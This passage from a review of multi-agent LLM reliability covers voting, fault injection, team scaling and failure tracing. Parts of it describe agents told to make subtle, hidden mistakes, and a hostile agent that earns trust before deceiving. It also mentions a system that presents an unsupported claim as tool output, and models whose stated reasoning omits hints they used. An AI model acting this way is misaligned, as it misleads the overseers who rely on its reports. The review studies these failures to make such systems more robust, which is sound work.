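The vote protects against a bad choice of model but does not clearly beat the best one, because two weak agents can outvote a strong one. On the harder substances, the lowest estimated failure rate is about 10 per cent for Gemini and about 42 per cent for Qwen. If they fail independently, both will fail on about 4 per cent of requests, which is nearly all of the vote's own lowest estimated failure rate. If the voting software failed on 5 per cent of requests, the vote would lose most of its advantage over Gemini alone.

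In the actual runs, the vote did better than this estimate. It corrected 36 of the 37 failures by individual agents, partly because Gemini and Qwen never failed on the same run. The one failed vote followed a server error that left only two agents, one of which omitted a hazard statement. The probability model had no term for server errors.

Ten readings of the same page are also not independent tests. When the researchers counted each substance only once, the range widened to 0.4–33.5 per cent for GPT-5-mini and 4.8–40.7 per cent for the vote. These ranges largely overlap, so nine substances are too few to show which system is more reliable.

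The study doesn't measure how often models share errors. It treats γ as an assumption, and changing γ made little difference in this case because shared failures in the study's mathematical model can't exceed the best agent's failures, and that agent hardly ever failed. The mathematical model doesn't account for a blind spot that Gemini and Qwen share but GPT-5-mini doesn't.

### Inserting faults deliberately

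Fault injection introduces errors on purpose to test how a team of agents responds. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) explains that many communication faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to wait for in a live system. The method is also useful for studying diagnosis, because the experimenter knows exactly where the fault began.

*Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) presents a tool that can alter messages between agents, language model calls and tool calls. It saves matching traces of the normal and altered runs, though users still have to compare them by hand. The report on military command systems recommends inserting faults wherever one agent delegates work to another. Testers can alter a correct output to imitate one of the MAST failure modes or replay a failure from an earlier trial.

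In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) compared team structures by making one agent faulty in each of six systems running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. They either rewrote the agent's instructions so that it made subtle mistakes or altered its messages. Performance fell by 23.7 per cent in linear teams, where messages pass in one direction, and by 10.5 per cent in flat teams, where all agents talk to one another. It fell by 5.5 per cent in hierarchical teams, where one agent sits above several others. However, the paper's conclusion gives drops of 12.1 and 9.2 per cent for the two methods in hierarchical teams, which can't average 5.5, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the figures.

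Huang and colleagues attribute the result to a senior agent that sees several answers to the same question. If so, redundancy may have protected these teams, and a hierarchy without it might do no better than a chain. The faulty agent was also usually a subordinate. When the researchers made a higher-level agent faulty, such as MetaGPT's product manager, the final code was worse than with a faulty programmer. This fits Reid and colleagues' warning that workers inherit an orchestrator's mistakes.

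More errors did not always do more harm. In three of the systems, code improved when the proportion of faulty lines in an altered message rose from 40 to 60 per cent, because the other agents noticed the problem and asked for corrections. Some inserted errors led to better results than no inserted errors. In one run, an agent wrote a Fibonacci function that contained a mistake, and the researchers added another just below it. A second agent spotted only the inserted mistake, but the first agent corrected both when it revised the code. Errors that looked like valid code, such as starting a loop at the wrong number, did more damage than broken syntax.

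The researchers then told every agent to challenge the results it received and added an inspector that reviewed and corrected all messages. In Self-collaboration, a linear team of an analyst, a coder and a tester, rewriting the coder's instructions had cut the share of programming problems solved from 76.2 to 43.3 per cent. With both checks, the share rose to 75.0 per cent, recovering 96.4 per cent of the loss. This result comes from one system with old models, but it shows that a team can contain many of its own errors if its agents have permission to question one another. When there was no fault, telling agents to challenge results lowered the score slightly, from 76.2 to 74.6 per cent, which may be due to false alarms or chance.

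### Faults that teams catch and faults that they follow

Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026) ran a broader experiment with newer models in *MAS-FIRE*. They inserted 15 types of fault into three systems by changing agents' instructions, rewriting their outputs or redirecting their messages. Each system ran once on GPT-5 and once on DeepSeek-V3. MetaGPT wrote code, Camel shopped on a simulated website and Table-Critic answered questions about tables. In Table-Critic, one agent produced an answer, a judge checked it and a third agent corrected it if the judge found a mistake. The robustness score covers only the tasks a system solved without a fault, and is the percentage of those it still solved with one.

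Ordinary software handled the mechanical faults well. MetaGPT filters out duplicate and circular messages before any agent reads them, and it kept a score above 93 per cent when the researchers inserted such messages. When they corrupted calls to tools, the systems detected the problem in at least 85 per cent of cases and always fixed the call. But fixing the call did not guarantee that the rest of the run recovered, and in some tests as few as about 61 per cent of those tasks succeeded.

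Faults in meaning were harder to contain. When an inserted plan could not be carried out, MetaGPT's score fell to between 44 and 56 per cent, while Table-Critic's stayed above 89 per cent. Jia and colleagues attribute the gap of up to 45 points to Table-Critic's checking-and-correction loop. This is plausible and agrees with the calculation for a checker, but the two systems were doing different tasks. Isolating the loop's effect would require adding it to MetaGPT or removing it from Table-Critic.

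Some of the lowest scores are hard to interpret. One type of fault made the user's request contradictory, for instance by asking for a 10 per cent discount on orders over 100 dollars but limiting the discount to 5 dollars. Another replaced "Sort by revenue descending" with a vague request to organize the data. MetaGPT scored no more than 13.7 per cent under these faults. But no program can satisfy contradictory requirements, and the sensible response to a vague request is to ask what the user wants, which some of the systems could not do.

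The most surprising result concerns obedience. In the "Blind Trust" test, the researchers told Table-Critic's judge to accept the first agent's answers without checking, then inserted mistakes into those answers. The team could recover only if the judge disobeyed. The table sets this result beside other faults for which the paper reports both models:

| Inserted fault | System | Score with GPT-5 (%) | Score with DeepSeek-V3 (%) |
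|---|---|---|---|
| False information | MetaGPT | 45.3 | 23.3 |
| Plan that cannot be carried out | MetaGPT | 55.9 | 43.8 |
| Conflicting roles for one agent | Table-Critic | 79.3 | 91.1 |
| Instruction to trust another agent, plus errors | Table-Critic | 6.3 | 70.6 |

GPT-5 outperformed DeepSeek-V3 on every task before the researchers inserted faults, and it coped better with false information and bad plans. Under Blind Trust, however, GPT-5 solved only about 22 of the 348 tasks it had originally solved, while DeepSeek-V3 solved about 221 of its 313. Jia and colleagues explain that GPT-5's judge followed the faulty instruction, whereas DeepSeek-V3's judge often ignored it and questioned the answers.

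The difference is far too large to be ordinary variation between runs, even though each task ran only once. The evidence for the explanation is weaker. The paper states that GPT-5's judge accepted the faulty reasoning in about 93.68 per cent of its failed cases, but that figure is exactly 100 minus the score of 6.32, so it may be the overall failure rate rather than a separate count of the judge's decisions. The comparison also covers only two models, and the advantage did not extend to every system, since MetaGPT and Camel scored zero under Blind Trust with both models.

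Choosing a less obedient model as the judge would be a poor solution, because it might also ignore a valid safety rule. Jia and colleagues suggest that agents should pause or raise a warning when instructions conflict with other evidence, and should check information against independent sources before doing anything irreversible. A check outside the judge's instructions would be more dependable, because one bad sentence could not disable both the judge and the check.

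### Hostile agents

A hostile agent is harder to contain than a faulty one because it can choose errors that other agents are unlikely to notice. Huang and colleagues tested a mild version of this by telling agents to make subtle mistakes, and compared the effect with that of inserting errors directly into messages. With GPT-3.5, the instructed agents reduced performance by 11.4 per cent and the inserted errors reduced it by 12.1 per cent. With GPT-4o, the reductions were 18.2 and 11.3 per cent. The researchers attribute the greater damage from the GPT-4o agents to the newer model being better at following the instruction to hide its mistakes.

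In a Byzantine fault, a member of a system may behave in any way, including sending different messages to different recipients. Patel and colleagues cite the classical result that a group needs at least 3f + 1 members to reach agreement despite f such faults. Three agents are enough to outvote one wrong answer if a trusted program counts the votes, but they need a fourth if they must reach agreement among themselves and one of them may be deceptive.

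*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) reports that teams of language-model agents withstood Byzantine faults better than teams of traditional software agents in several topologies. It proposes giving more weight to messages from agents with higher measured confidence. That helps only if more confident agents are more often right, and the debating agents in Pitre and colleagues' study stated almost as much confidence when they were wrong as when they were right. A hostile agent would also have an incentive to appear confident.

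The probability models offer little help against a hostile agent. A success rate measures how often an agent was right on past tasks, and a hostile agent can get all of those right before giving a wrong answer on an important one.

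## What changes as agents are added

A larger team can check more work and search more sources, but its members also have to divide the task, read one another's messages and combine their results. Kim and colleagues compared these benefits and drawbacks on six benchmarks, using a single agent and the independent, centralized, decentralized and hybrid topologies. They ran nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, but one became unavailable before the last two benchmarks, leaving 260 configurations. Most teams had three workers.

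### Six kinds of task

The table gives a single agent's average success rate on each benchmark and the relative change in two of the team designs.

| Task | Tools | Success of a single agent (%) | Change with a centralized team (%) | Change with an independent team (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web research | 3 | 31.8 | +0.2 | −35 |
| Work in a computer terminal | 2 | 34.4 | −19.2 | +1.7 |
| Financial analysis | 5 | 34.9 | +80.8 | +57 |
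| Software repair | 7 | 52.2 | −3.1 | −14.9 |
| Sequential planning | 4 | 56.8 | −50.3 | −70.0 |
| Office tasks | 16 | 62.9 | −1.2 | −11 |

Success in financial analysis rose from 34.9 to 63.1 per cent of tasks, a relative gain of 80.8 per cent. In planning, every team design did worse than a single agent, with independent teams succeeding on 17.0 per cent of tasks compared with 56.8 per cent for a single agent. The average change across all teams and benchmarks was −0.3 per cent, which is a poor guide to any particular task.

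The planning benchmark uses crafting tasks from the game Minecraft. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves six blocks of diorite onto the crafting grid and crafts the wall. A centralized team split this task among three agents. One researched the recipe, another checked the inventory and the third did the crafting. But looking up a recipe takes one step and every agent can see the inventory, so only the third agent's work was necessary. The team used much of its budget on messages about the other two jobs.

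Financial analysis divides more naturally among agents. A single agent searched the news, then company filings, and ran out of steps before covering much. In a centralized team, one agent could read the filings while others looked at regulation and operations, and the orchestrator combined the findings.

Teams also took far more turns per task. A single agent averaged 7.2, compared with 11.4 for independent teams, 26.1 for decentralized, 27.7 for centralized and 44.3 for hybrid teams. Kim and colleagues express these increases as overheads of 58, 263, 285 and 515 per cent. They sometimes call them message overheads, but the percentages match the extra turns, and independent workers had a 58 per cent overhead even though they sent one another no messages.

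The researchers say they gave every system the same token budget so a team could not win just by doing more work. But they also report that single agents and centralized teams had almost equal average success rates, while single agents had about three times as many successes per 1,000 tokens. Both results can be true only if the centralized teams used about three times as many tokens. In that case, the losses in planning are even more striking, and extra computation may explain part of the gain in finance.

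From these results, Kim and colleagues derive a threshold of about 45 per cent for a single agent's success rate. Above it, additional agents tend not to help, because fewer failures remain to be corrected and coordination still adds overhead. There are exceptions on both sides of the threshold. Decentralized teams did 5.6 per cent better than the single agent in office tasks, and centralized teams did worse than the single agent in terminal work.

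The statistical support for the threshold is also weaker than the paper suggests. Results from the same benchmark resemble one another, so the researchers repeated their analysis treating the data as six clusters. The term for the threshold effect, which combines single-agent success with the number of agents, was then no longer significant (p = 0.105). The single-agent success rate by itself remained significant, but that shows only that teams also tend to do better on tasks that one agent does well.

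The full equation predicts success from the model's ability, the numbers of tools and agents, and several measures of coordination. It accounted for about 37 per cent of the variation in success (R² = 0.373) when tested on configurations left out of the fitting. A version without the coordination measures reached an R² of 0.360, so they added little.

The equation was better at ranking designs than at predicting scores, and it picked the best design for 87 per cent of the held-out configurations. It did worse on web research with three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash, wrongly predicting each time that a hybrid team would be best. The best team beat the single agent by 3, 14 and 14 percentage points respectively, so teams still helped on this task even with stronger models.

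### What the error amplification figures measure

Kim and colleagues also report that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralized teams 4.4 times. The first figure cannot mean that an independent team gives 17 times as many wrong answers as a single agent. Single agents failed on 53.4 per cent of tasks on average, so even a team that failed every time would have less than twice their error rate.

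The two figures are estimates from the tokens in execution traces and are meant to capture the extra work that coordination failures cause. The figure for independent teams is hard to interpret, because the same study records no coordination failures in teams whose workers never communicate.

The ratio of task error rates is closer to what most readers will have in mind:

task error ratio = (1 − team's success rate) / (1 − single agent's success rate)

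For independent teams on the planning benchmark, the ratio of the team's error rate to the single agent's is 0.830 / 0.432, or about 1.9. For centralized teams in financial analysis, it is 0.369 / 0.651, or about 0.57, so the team made just over half as many errors as the single agent. Kim and colleagues give a general range of 1.1 to 1.3. Their average success rates imply a ratio of 1.18 for independent teams and between 0.98 and 1.03 for the other three designs.

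The large differences in the trace estimates did not explain success well either. Error amplification had no significant effect once the equation included the other measures (p = 0.66).

Single agents failed to use a fact established earlier at rates of 15.8 to 25.2 per cent, compared with 8.3 per cent for centralized teams, which have an orchestrator. But agents that communicate can misread messages or assign the same work twice. These coordination failures occurred at a rate of 1.8 per cent in centralized teams, 3.2 per cent in decentralized teams and 12.4 per cent in hybrid teams. Hybrid teams also have the most kinds of link between agents for an investigator to check.

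### The inverted U

Most of those comparisons concerned team design rather than size. In a smaller test with up to nine agents, Gemini-2.0 Flash performed best with seven, while the stronger Gemini-2.5 Pro peaked with fewer agents in decentralized teams. This fits poorly with Kim and colleagues' prediction that, on a fixed budget, each agent has too little left to reason with once a team exceeds three or four members.

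Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, varied the number of agents from one to eight. The agents took turns in a shared conversation for three rounds, each reading everything written so far, and the first agent then gave the answer. All ran on the same model but were assigned different personalities, beliefs and areas of expertise. Most tests used multiple-choice questions on subjects such as algebra, physics and philosophy.

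With models of about 70 billion parameters, accuracy often rose and then fell as agents were added. With models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, it fell from the start. Li and colleagues apply their rule only to teams for which at least two team sizes match or beat the single agent. This condition partly builds the initial rise into the rule, so the later fall is more informative.

The amount of reading grows much faster than the number of agents. In three rounds, two agents write six messages. Each agent reads all the earlier messages before writing its own, so together they read 0 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 messages before the final answer. Eight agents write 24 messages in three rounds and read 276, which is more than 18 times as much reading for four times as many agents.

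Language models can also perform worse on long inputs, regardless of content. To separate this effect from the number of agents, Li and colleagues added neutral filler so that every conversation had the same length. Qwen2.5-72B's score on abstract algebra still rose from 60.8 per cent with two agents to 72.5 per cent with four, then fell to 64.7 per cent with eight. Length alone therefore does not explain the pattern, but the test cannot show which aspect of the discussion causes the decline.

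The sample was small, however, with only 17 questions per subject, each repeated three times, so the rise from two agents to four amounts to six more correct answers out of 51. A similar decline in a different setup strengthens the case. When Llama-3.1-70B agents debated in AutoGen, a widely used framework, accuracy in algebra fell from 75 per cent with four or five agents to 50 per cent with six.

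Philosophy was an exception for Llama, whose accuracy fell and then partly recovered as agents were added. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a question about Aristotle's idea of incontinence, which means knowing that something is wrong and doing it anyway. Two or three agents stayed on the subject. With four or five, the discussion filled up with apologies and praise, and some agents confused the idea with a different Greek concept. With eight, so many agents repeated the correct answer that it outweighed the confusion. Repetition can restore an answer that most agents already know, but it helps less in algebra, where one wrong step can ruin the rest of a solution.

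### The collaboration tax

Adding agents often means dividing up information. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, measured the cost of doing so for the smallest possible team. They gave one agent all the facts needed for a puzzle, then gave two agents on the same model half the facts each and let them talk. The collaboration tax is

tax = average score of one fully informed agent − average score of the pair

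The study tested 11 models on 32 puzzles about paths, relationships and constraints, with 50 attempts in each condition. The weakest models lost about half of their score when the information was split. Stronger models lost less, but their scores also fell. The loss was largest on path puzzles for every model and smallest on constraint puzzles.

Sun and colleagues trace the losses to four stages of a conversation. In a maze, for example, one agent might assume that a square in its partner's half is open, fail to ask, and propose a route before the two have combined their maps. The partner might then accept the route without following it from start to finish. The researchers added an instruction for each stage to the agents' prompts and recovered 38.3 per cent of the tax. They then left out one instruction at a time:

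| Stage | What goes wrong | Tax recovered without the instruction for this stage (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | An agent makes a claim that neither half of the facts supports | 27.7 |
| Querying | Neither agent asks the other for a specific fact | 18.4 |
| Integration | An agent settles on an answer before the two sets of facts have been combined | 36.3 |
| Re-derivation | The other agent accepts the answer without working it out again | 9.9 |

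The instruction to work the answer out again (re-derivation) made the clearest difference. The confidence intervals for the other stages overlap heavily with the result for all four instructions, so their ranking is uncertain. A language model labelled the stages, and its agreement with human experts was weakest for re-derivation (κ = 0.51).

The experiment supports the argument that some team failures come from poor communication rather than lack of ability. As with the failed login that Cemri and colleagues describe, an investigator would need to read the messages to see what went wrong.

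The tax is not necessarily a general penalty for using teams, because Sun and colleagues deliberately chose puzzles that one agent could solve when it had all the facts. Dividing such a task has little benefit, whereas a real team may exist because the material is too large for one agent or because different departments hold it. The study also tested only pairs of agents.

A weak model paired with a strong one scored higher than two weak models but lower than two strong ones. Two Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents scored 0.869, two GPT-4.1-nano agents scored 0.352, and a mixed pair scored 0.73. Kim and colleagues found a similar shortfall in web research, where seven centralized teams with mixed models scored on average 12.6 percentage points below teams using only the stronger model.

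### Consistency across repeated runs

A team that performs better on average is not necessarily more predictable. In *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, Sander, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested systems of one, three, five and seven agents on a benchmark of more than 80 terminal tasks, from basic operating-system work to server management. They ran most combinations of team and model three to five times. For each combination, they listed the tasks solved at least once and counted how many runs solved each one.

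With the two smaller models in the study, GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini, the five-agent system was the most accurate. It contained an explorer, a solver, a tester, an approver and an agent that wrote the final summary. The seven-agent version did worse, which Sander and colleagues attribute to timeouts and limitations of the evaluation. Results were still inconsistent between runs at every size.

The larger systems also had more specialized roles and more opportunities to send work back for revision, so the study does not isolate the effect of the number of agents. Developers usually add agents and roles together, though, so the finding that extra testers and approvers did not remove the inconsistency is still relevant to them.

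Inconsistency makes repairs harder to judge. Suppose a team of agents solves a task in half of its attempts. After a failed run, an engineer changes one prompt and runs the task again, and it succeeds. It would have succeeded half the time without the change, so the engineer needs several runs of both versions to know whether the repair worked.

More consistent results are not always a good sign. Li and colleagues found that the largest teams sometimes became more stable because they gave wrong answers more reliably, an effect the paper calls "pseudo-stability". Such a team would score highly on the consistency measure used by Rabanser and colleagues.

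### A team of 128 agents

Changing how agents share work can raise the limits considerably. Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination*, argue that teams scale badly when agents receive everything their colleagues write. In their system, ScaleMAS, agents publish short messages to a shared store instead of contacting one another. Each message lists the earlier messages or documents it builds on. Other agents search the store, and each search returns only a limited number of messages, ranked by relevance and by how often later messages have cited them, much as a web search engine uses links.

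Each search returns a limited amount of text, however large the team. With the small model Qwen3.5-9B, going from one agent to 16 raised the success rate from 38.1 to 65.3 per cent in web research and from 24 to 56 per cent in theorem proving. In an all-to-all debate on the same web research benchmark, going from two agents to 16 increased token use from 5.6 million to 48.5 million per question, while accuracy stayed between 28 and 32 per cent.

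Qi and colleagues extended two of their four benchmarks to 128 agents. Performance on theorem proving made most of its gains by 16 agents and then levelled off just below 60 per cent. Performance on the other benchmark, in which agents look for contradictions planted in software documentation, kept improving with each doubling of the number of agents and reached 50.9 per cent.

That second result deserves some caution. The researchers designed the benchmark themselves, partly to reward combining information from many agents. The version in the large test contained 160 short passages, not many more than the number of agents. Its scoring did not penalize false reports, so a larger team could score higher simply by reporting more suspected contradictions. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since two other team designs did not exceed 7 per cent at any size, but a score that penalized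 false reports would be more convincing.

In a separate test, four agents with a shared store solved 55.1 per cent of web research questions. They solved 46.8 per cent when each agent could read only its own messages, and 38.0 per cent with no store. About half of the improvement therefore came from reading one another's work, and the other half from each agent having an organized memory of its own work.

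These results conflict less directly with those of Kim and colleagues than they may seem to, because web research and the search for contradictions can be divided among many agents, as financial analysis can, and ScaleMAS was not tested on a task like crafting. Its results do show that adding agents need not cause the decline seen in debates. But 128 agents is far fewer than the roughly 1,200 involved in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

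ScaleMAS also tolerated agent failures well. In one test, seven working agents scored 19.4 per cent on finding contradictions, with or without an eighth agent that failed at every step. In another, eight agents that randomly missed 80 per cent of their steps solved 22 per cent of the theorems, compared with 2 per cent for a single agent under the same conditions and about 49 per cent for eight uninterrupted agents. A centralized system lost more than half its score when agents missed only 20 per cent of their steps, because the orchestrator could drop out too.

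A missing agent is easier to tolerate than a misleading one. The permanently failing agent in this experiment published nothing, so it could not introduce a false claim for others to cite. Frequently cited messages tended to be useful, with 85 per cent of the most-cited fifth contributing to correct answers compared with 29 per cent of the least-cited. But agents could also build on a plausible mistake, and the ranking would then show that mistake to more of them, a possibility Qi and colleagues did not test.

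The study also provides some evidence about tracing failures. With two agents, 9 per cent of correct answers in web research relied on a key document that another agent had found and the answering agent had never opened. With eight agents, the share was 24 per cent. An investigator who looked only at the answering agent's history would therefore miss that part of the reasoning more often in the larger team. But each message lists what it builds on, so the investigator could follow the references back. With a good record of the whole team, larger teams may be no harder to diagnose.

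### Longer runs, more tools and more users

A system can become more complex without gaining any agents. A longer run gives a single agent more chances to make a mistake, as the chain calculation showed, and more material to overlook. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (He, 2026) examined 600 records of research agents and measured how often they used the web sources they had found. Among sources found when an agent had 6 to 12 opportunities left to open one, the agents used 11.5 per cent of those that came after 5 to 15 others, but 3.0 per cent of those that came after more than 250. Automated methods also have more trouble finding the step responsible for a failure in a long record.

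Dividing the work can shorten each agent's record, but every layer of delegation adds a handover. One analysis estimates that about one instruction in sixteen between agents leads to work that misses its purpose. In its model, a two-layer system passes on 53.6 per cent of the findings that a single agent would have retained, and a three-layer system passes on 28.7 per cent. These figures probably exaggerate the loss, because most of it is derived from how often an agent mentioned a search result in its next turn, and a competent researcher ignores many irrelevant ones.

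The effect of additional tools is less certain than Kim and colleagues suggest. They conclude that teams suffer more when a task involves many tools, because each agent has less of the budget left for using them. But the number of tools varied only between benchmarks, so its effect is hard to separate from the other differences between finance, planning and office work, and it was not significant when they treated the benchmarks as clusters (p = 0.205). The direction of the coefficient is also hard to reconcile with their conclusion. Taken alone, it implies that efficient designs do relatively worse as tools are added, and the most efficient design in the study was the single agent. The benchmarks with the most and fewest tools in the table do not support a simple rule either, since teams did reasonably well with the 16 office tools and centralized teams did poorly with the two terminal tools.

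The number of users is the least studied of these differences. All the experiments described here gave a team one task at a time with one definition of success, and Kim and colleagues list interaction with several users as a condition that still needs testing. Users can want incompatible things. If two managers ask the same office agents to reserve the last free meeting room, one manager will not get it, even if no agent makes an error. Users may also have different rights to information. A shared store like the one in ScaleMAS would need to keep confidential findings from one user's task out of the search results for another's. Changing the number of agents would not solve this problem.

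## What must be recorded before a failure can be explained

Failures in a large team of agents may be no harder to diagnose than those in a small one if the log records what information each agent had when it acted. Many logs contain only the agents' outputs. To measure how much the missing information matters, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) built TraceElephant, a collection of failed runs with complete traces. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, they tested how well a language model could locate each failure when parts of the trace were missing.

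### The contents of a trace

| Field | What it holds | What an investigator can check |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The user's request in its original wording | Whether an agent altered the task when passing it on |
| Agent and step number | Which agent acted, and when | What had already happened at that point |
| Full input | Everything the model received for the step, including instructions, history and messages | Whether the agent had the information it needed |
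| Output | The text that the model produced | Whether the agent passed on what it knew |
| Tool calls and results | The tool's name, the arguments, the raw result and whether the call succeeded | Whether an agent's claims match what the tool returned |
| Configuration | The team's members, prompts, tools, models and settings | Whether the instructions were faulty or have since changed |
| Code version | The program that routes messages and assembles inputs | Whether the software dropped or altered something |

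Chen and colleagues recorded most of this without changing the agents' code. They used a program that sits between the agents and the model and copies every request and response. The copies contain the text the model received, which may differ from what the programmer meant to send.

In addition to prompts, the configuration includes the stopping rule, the program that interprets the model's output, and the state of the environment, according to *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026). The paper also recommends saving both the settings that a developer requested and the settings that the software actually sent. Hardware can matter too, because the number and version of the graphics processors can change a model's answers (*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*).

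TraceElephant numbers the steps in a single sequence, which works because only one component of its systems acts at a time. When agents work in parallel, a step number doesn't show whether one agent had seen another's result. *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) therefore saves both the order of events and a graph of which events depended on which.

### One output with two explanations

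Chen and colleagues illustrate their format with a short trace about planning a first visit to Walt Disney World. A search agent looks up parks and ticket options, a planner drafts a three-day itinerary, and a verifier approves it.

Suppose the search agent had found a notice that one park would be closed on the second day, and the planner still scheduled a visit there that day. A log of outputs would show the notice and the faulty plan, but not whether the planner had received the notice. If the planner received it and failed to use it, an engineer should change the planner's instructions or model. If the software never passed it on, the engineer should change the code that assembles the planner's input. In the sample trace, the planner's input at this step is one sentence stating that the parks and ticket options "have been retrieved", without any of the results. A real planner that received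 only that sentence would have had no information about the closure.

The sample also contains a smaller discrepancy. The user asked about a first-time visitor, but the question in the verifier's input is whether the plan is feasible for a family. The verifier replied only that the plan is feasible, so someone who read only the outputs would not notice that it had answered a different question.

Chen and colleagues estimate that developers can't reliably attribute at least 21 per cent (about 39) of the 184 failures in Who&When, an earlier benchmark whose traces contain the agents' outputs but not their inputs. The researchers recovered the missing inputs for one of these failures by running the system again, which made the cause much clearer. But a new run can produce different inputs from the original, so rerunning the system is a poor substitute for recording the inputs the first time.

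### How much full traces help

TraceElephant contains the 220 runs that failed out of 380 recorded. Captain-Agent, which assembles a new team for each task, produced 85 of the failures, and Magentic-One, which has a fixed team under an orchestrator, produced 91. The other 44 came from SWE-agent, a single agent that repairs software. The researchers treated its planning and tool-use modules as separate components, but these 44 failures, a fifth of the benchmark, involve no communication between agents.

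Three people with experience debugging multi-agent systems labeled the agent and step responsible for each failure. Agreement between their independent labels, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step. They then settled the doubtful cases together.

In the main test, GPT-4o searched each trace for the responsible agent and step. It also had the correct answer to the task or, for software repairs, the test results. The table shows how often it agreed with the human labels:

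| Parts of the trace available | Right agent (%) | Right step (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 66 | 30 |
| No metadata (task, configuration and system design) | 57 | 23 |
| No inputs | 56 | 19 |
| No metadata or inputs | 54 | 17 |

The paper's claim that full traces improve accuracy by up to 76 per cent refers to the relative increase in step-level accuracy, from 17 to 30 per cent. Inputs matter more than metadata, since removing inputs alone lowers accuracy by 11 points. The losses from removing inputs and removing metadata overlap, probably because an agent's instructions appear in both its configuration and its input.

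Even with everything available, GPT-4o named the wrong step in seven runs out of ten. Early mistakes were especially hard to find. In Magentic-One, step-level accuracy was 8 per cent for failures that began in the first third of a run and 52 per cent for those in the last third. Overall accuracy fell to 59 per cent for identifying the agent and 26 per cent for identifying the step when the correct answer to the task was withheld. Engineers investigating a live system often lack that answer. Newer models may do better, as the study included none from 2026.

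Chen and colleagues also let the model test its diagnoses by replay, which means rerunning a system from a recorded point, often with one change. The model proposed up to three suspect steps and described what each should have produced. Software then reran the task up to the suspect step and altered the input to steer the agent away from the mistake, and the model assessed whether the next three steps improved.

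Replay raised step-level accuracy from 30.3 to 33.3 per cent. That is two more correct runs for each of the three systems, or six out of 220. Agent-level accuracy barely changed, rising from 65.9 to 66.7 per cent.

The small gain is weak evidence of what replay could achieve, because the researchers did not run the tasks to the end. They had found that correcting a mistake often did not make the whole task succeed, and that longer continuations introduced more random variation. Their test can show that an agent behaves better after a correction, but not that the original mistake caused the failure.

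### Why a failed run is hard to repeat

A language model calculates probabilities for the next token and usually picks one at random. Setting its "temperature" to zero makes it always pick the most probable token, yet the same request can still produce different answers. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains why. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result:

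(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0
0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

A server handles requests from several users in one batch, and the batch size affects the order in which it adds numbers. A user may therefore get a different answer just because the server is busier. In a reasoning model, which writes out a long train of thought before answering, a tiny rounding difference near the start can lead to a different argument and a different answer.

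Developers who run a model on their own servers can fix the order of the arithmetic, but this slows the model down. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34 per cent, compared with 61.5 per cent for Thinking Machines Lab's version. Customers of a hosted model generally don't have this option. According to Shah's *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), some leading models may not accept a temperature setting either.

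External services can also change between runs. Luan and colleagues studied 536 failed web tasks from three multi-agent frameworks, all using DeepSeek-V4-Flash at temperature zero. When they reran whole tasks, the same failure occurred 68 per cent of the time. When they supplied the recorded model and tool responses up to the suspect step and ran the system live from there, the figure rose to 81 per cent. In one of these replays, Wikipedia's server refused a request that it had answered in the original run.

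In 71 per cent of cases, the recorded part covered only two or three events, so most of the run still ran live. When it covered at least nine events, replay reproduced the failure 26 percentage points more often than a full rerun did. A language model judged whether two failures were the same. The researchers checked 72 of its judgments and confirmed five errors, all of them matches it had missed.

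Successful runs were no more stable. When Luan and colleagues repeated 54 of them three times each, 39 failed at least once. A rerun can also succeed while the original fault remains. In one task, the system had to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve between 2014 and 2023. The original run failed because the system could not extract the weather data. A rerun did not find the data either, but gave the accepted answer of 30 per cent by relying on general weather patterns.

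Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, deal with lucky recoveries by using a placebo, as in a drug trial. They restore the environment to an earlier state, replace one action, and let the same agent continue five times. Then they do the same with the original action. In simple terms,

effect of the correction = success rate after the new action − success rate after the original action

If four of five runs succeed after the correction and one of five succeeds after the original action, the correction's effect is 60 percentage points. Without the placebo runs that repeat the original action, the investigator would put the effect at 80 points.

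This test requires an environment that software can restore exactly. Canale and Soulis use a simulated online shop and check that every earlier observation is byte-for-byte identical before they change anything. A real shop can't be restored this way because, for example, it can't take back an email that a customer has read. Shah also limits his replays to simulated tools.

Recorded responses help only while the agent makes the same requests. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a system that reuses a stored response only when the new request matches the recorded one exactly. But a successful correction will often lead the agent to make a new request, which has no recorded response. The response then has to come from a live tool or a simulation, and the investigator should know which.

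### Messages and stated reasoning as evidence

Much of a trace is in ordinary language, which can make it seem easier to interpret than it is. A message between agents establishes what the recipient received, but not whether the content was true or why the sender wrote it. In one Magentic-One run that Luan and colleagues examined, the system presented a claim about a distance as though it came from a routing service, but the service had returned no result. An investigator would need the tool record to notice this.

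The same caution applies to a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before an answer. Researchers call this reasoning faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer. In a common test, they put a hint in the question and see whether the model uses it without mentioning it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews earlier studies and finds that models frequently do. Some models also keep writing reasoning long after they have settled on an answer. However, reasoning tends to be more faithful when the model needs it to solve the problem, so the written steps of a difficult calculation are better evidence than a short justification for an easy choice.

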